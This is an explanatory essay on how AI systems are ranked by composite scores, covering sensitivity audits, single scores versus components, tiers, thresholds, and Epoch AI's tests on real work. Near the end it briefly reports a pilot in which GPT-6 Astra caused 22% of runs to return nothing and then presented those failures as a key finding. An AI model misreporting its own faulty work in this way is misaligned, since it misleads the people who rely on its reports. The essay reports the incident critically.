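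The analysis varied the weights, the treatment of missing data and the rule for combining the three pillars. It used 1,000 random sets of weights, keeping each pillar's weight within 25% of its original value of one third. Missing data were either left as gaps, as in the index, or estimated. The pillars were combined either with the index's own formula, which takes a geometric mean of spending and tax and then averages the result with labour, or with a geometric mean of all three. These options give four versions of the method, each run with 1,000 sets of weights, for a total of 4,000 rankings. A country's 90% interval leaves out the most extreme tenth of its ranks.

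| Country | Published rank | Median rank | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Finland | 7 | 6 | 6–7 |
| Thailand | 73 | 92 | 61–126 |
| Georgia | 89 | 125 | 74–144 |
| India | 134 | 133 | 124–136 |

Finland's rank hardly depends on the method, whereas Georgia could be just above the middle of the list or close to the bottom. Georgia falls at least 20 places if the analysts estimate the missing data or use the geometric mean. Estimating the missing data moved eight countries by at least 20 places, although only about 9% of countries had gaps in any pillar.

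Saisana and d'Hombres call the ranks reliable for most countries because 75% of the published ranks are fewer than four places from the country's median rank across the formulas they tried. This shows only that the published formula is fairly typical of that set, not that a country's rank is precise. Only about a third of the countries had an interval narrower than five places either way. Saisana and d'Hombres acknowledge this in their audit and advise readers to use the intervals.

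The same comparison can show that a ranking's formula is unusual. Paruolo and colleagues present simulations of two university rankings. The published rank fell outside the 99% interval for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and for 250 of 400 in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking.

The "90%" in these intervals describes only the auditors' set of alternatives, as with random weights, because the auditors assumed that the data had no errors and gave each version of the method an equal share of the simulations. The intervals are therefore not margins of error in the usual sense. AI benchmarks usually have substantial sampling error, so an interval for an AI system should include it, by resampling tasks and weights together.

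### The dispute over single scores

People who defend single scores point out that a buyer has to choose one system and a regulator has to apply the same rule to every company. A published formula gives both of them an answer that others can recompute. Reporting the components separately doesn't remove the value judgement, because a manager who picks a system from a table of ten columns has also weighted the columns, without writing the weights down.

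The critics reply that publishing the weights doesn't justify them. A 2009 report led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, which Paruolo and colleagues quote, found that developers of composite indices often state their weights openly, but that the "normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified". For example, a reader who sees "cost efficiency, 0.2" isn't told that this weight implies that a finished task is worth $30.

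A composite score can also hide the information a reader needs for a particular choice. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 on the index's software engineering benchmarks. A software company that read only the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

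The score also leaves out some information, such as the time and cost of each task. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, but O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That delay rules it out for someone who needs an answer during a phone call.

Choosing which tests to include is also a judgement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and law. They leave out government and real estate because they want to measure the fields where frontier models will have the most impact. They state this reason clearly, so a city government can see that the ranking wasn't made for it.

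Critics are right that a single score hides information, but most of their objections are to publishing it without its components and the reasons behind it. If a regulator uses a weighted sum to decide whether a company may release a system, however, a low price or a high success rate can offset a failed safety test, even if the formula is published. The regulator therefore needs separate requirements for components where good results elsewhere must not offset a failure.

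### Tiers, thresholds and other middle courses

Tiers group systems whose scores are too close to separate. On a leaderboard for building 3D scenes, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a score of 1,271 for Fable, with a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204, with an interval of 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,202. Putting Fable in its own tier and the other two together in the next is more accurate than ranking those two second and third.

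Scores don't always divide into clear tiers. If three systems score 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62 and only gaps above 0.055 are significant, the middle system is indistinguishable from both of the others, but the top and bottom systems are distinguishable from each other. Any boundary between tiers would then be arbitrary. Tiers also account only for measurement error, so they can still differ between designers. The first designer's top tier is Thorough and Balanced, and the second designer's is Frugal alone.

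If a website's readers have different needs and disagree about what matters, it can let them set the weights themselves. Few people know what weight they would give to cost efficiency, though, so the site should ask how much a finished task is worth to them and calculate the weights from that. User-set weights don't produce a common ranking that a competition could use. Most visitors will probably keep the default weights, so the site still needs to justify those. A vendor could also choose flattering weights and publish a screenshot of the result, so the site should print the weights next to every score.

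A Pareto frontier needs no weights, but it only discards poor options, and all three invented policies are on it.

Minimum thresholds suit cases where falling short on one component makes the rest irrelevant. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects that an agent completes at least as well as a paid professional. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A client can interpret those percentages directly, but a high threshold hides progress below it. When the index launched, the best agent scored only 2.5%, which left little room to tell agents apart.

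A small measurement error can also change whether a system passes a threshold. Suppose a buyer requires average progress of 60%, Balanced's true average is 65%, and progress varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.30. In a test of 50 new tasks, Balanced would fail the requirement about 12% of the time. The evaluator should therefore publish the margin by which each system passed or failed, and test borderline systems on more tasks.

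Buyers usually do best to set a few thresholds and then rank the systems that pass by net value. This leaves fewer weights to argue about, and a buyer can make the remaining judgements about what is unacceptable and what a finished task is worth.

### An index compared with real work

Epoch AI has compared models on work that its own staff do. In the October round, researchers gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of rubric items that an output meets, where the rubric lists what Epoch would judge an employee on. A model would need to score 100% on a task before Epoch could hand that task over to it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, although Astra was ahead on the Epoch Capabilities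 Index.

The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees. Which of the two newer models ranks higher depends on the composite. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, while Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx.

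The November result shows that a system can lead a composite ranking and still not be good enough for a particular employer's work. A ranking compares systems with each other, whereas the employee standard doesn't depend on how other systems perform.

The index is a scale for comparing models and has no pass mark for any job, so a highly ranked model can do a job poorly without the index being wrong. Different weights wouldn't help, because they can change the order of the models but not the quality of their work.

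The October tie is weak evidence about how well the index predicts real work, because it covers only two models and 11 tasks. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 9 points, so equal averages would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 18 points. A proper test would need hand-graded results for many models, including weak ones.

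The hand-graded average is also a composite, made up of rubric items. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier items. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. One mistake like that can make a report unusable even if the report meets most of the other items.

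An organisation could not stop checking the work of any of the six models in the November round. If it plans to keep a person in charge, it can still use a ranking to look for the model whose drafts need the least correction, though it would have to weigh better drafts against the model's price and speed.
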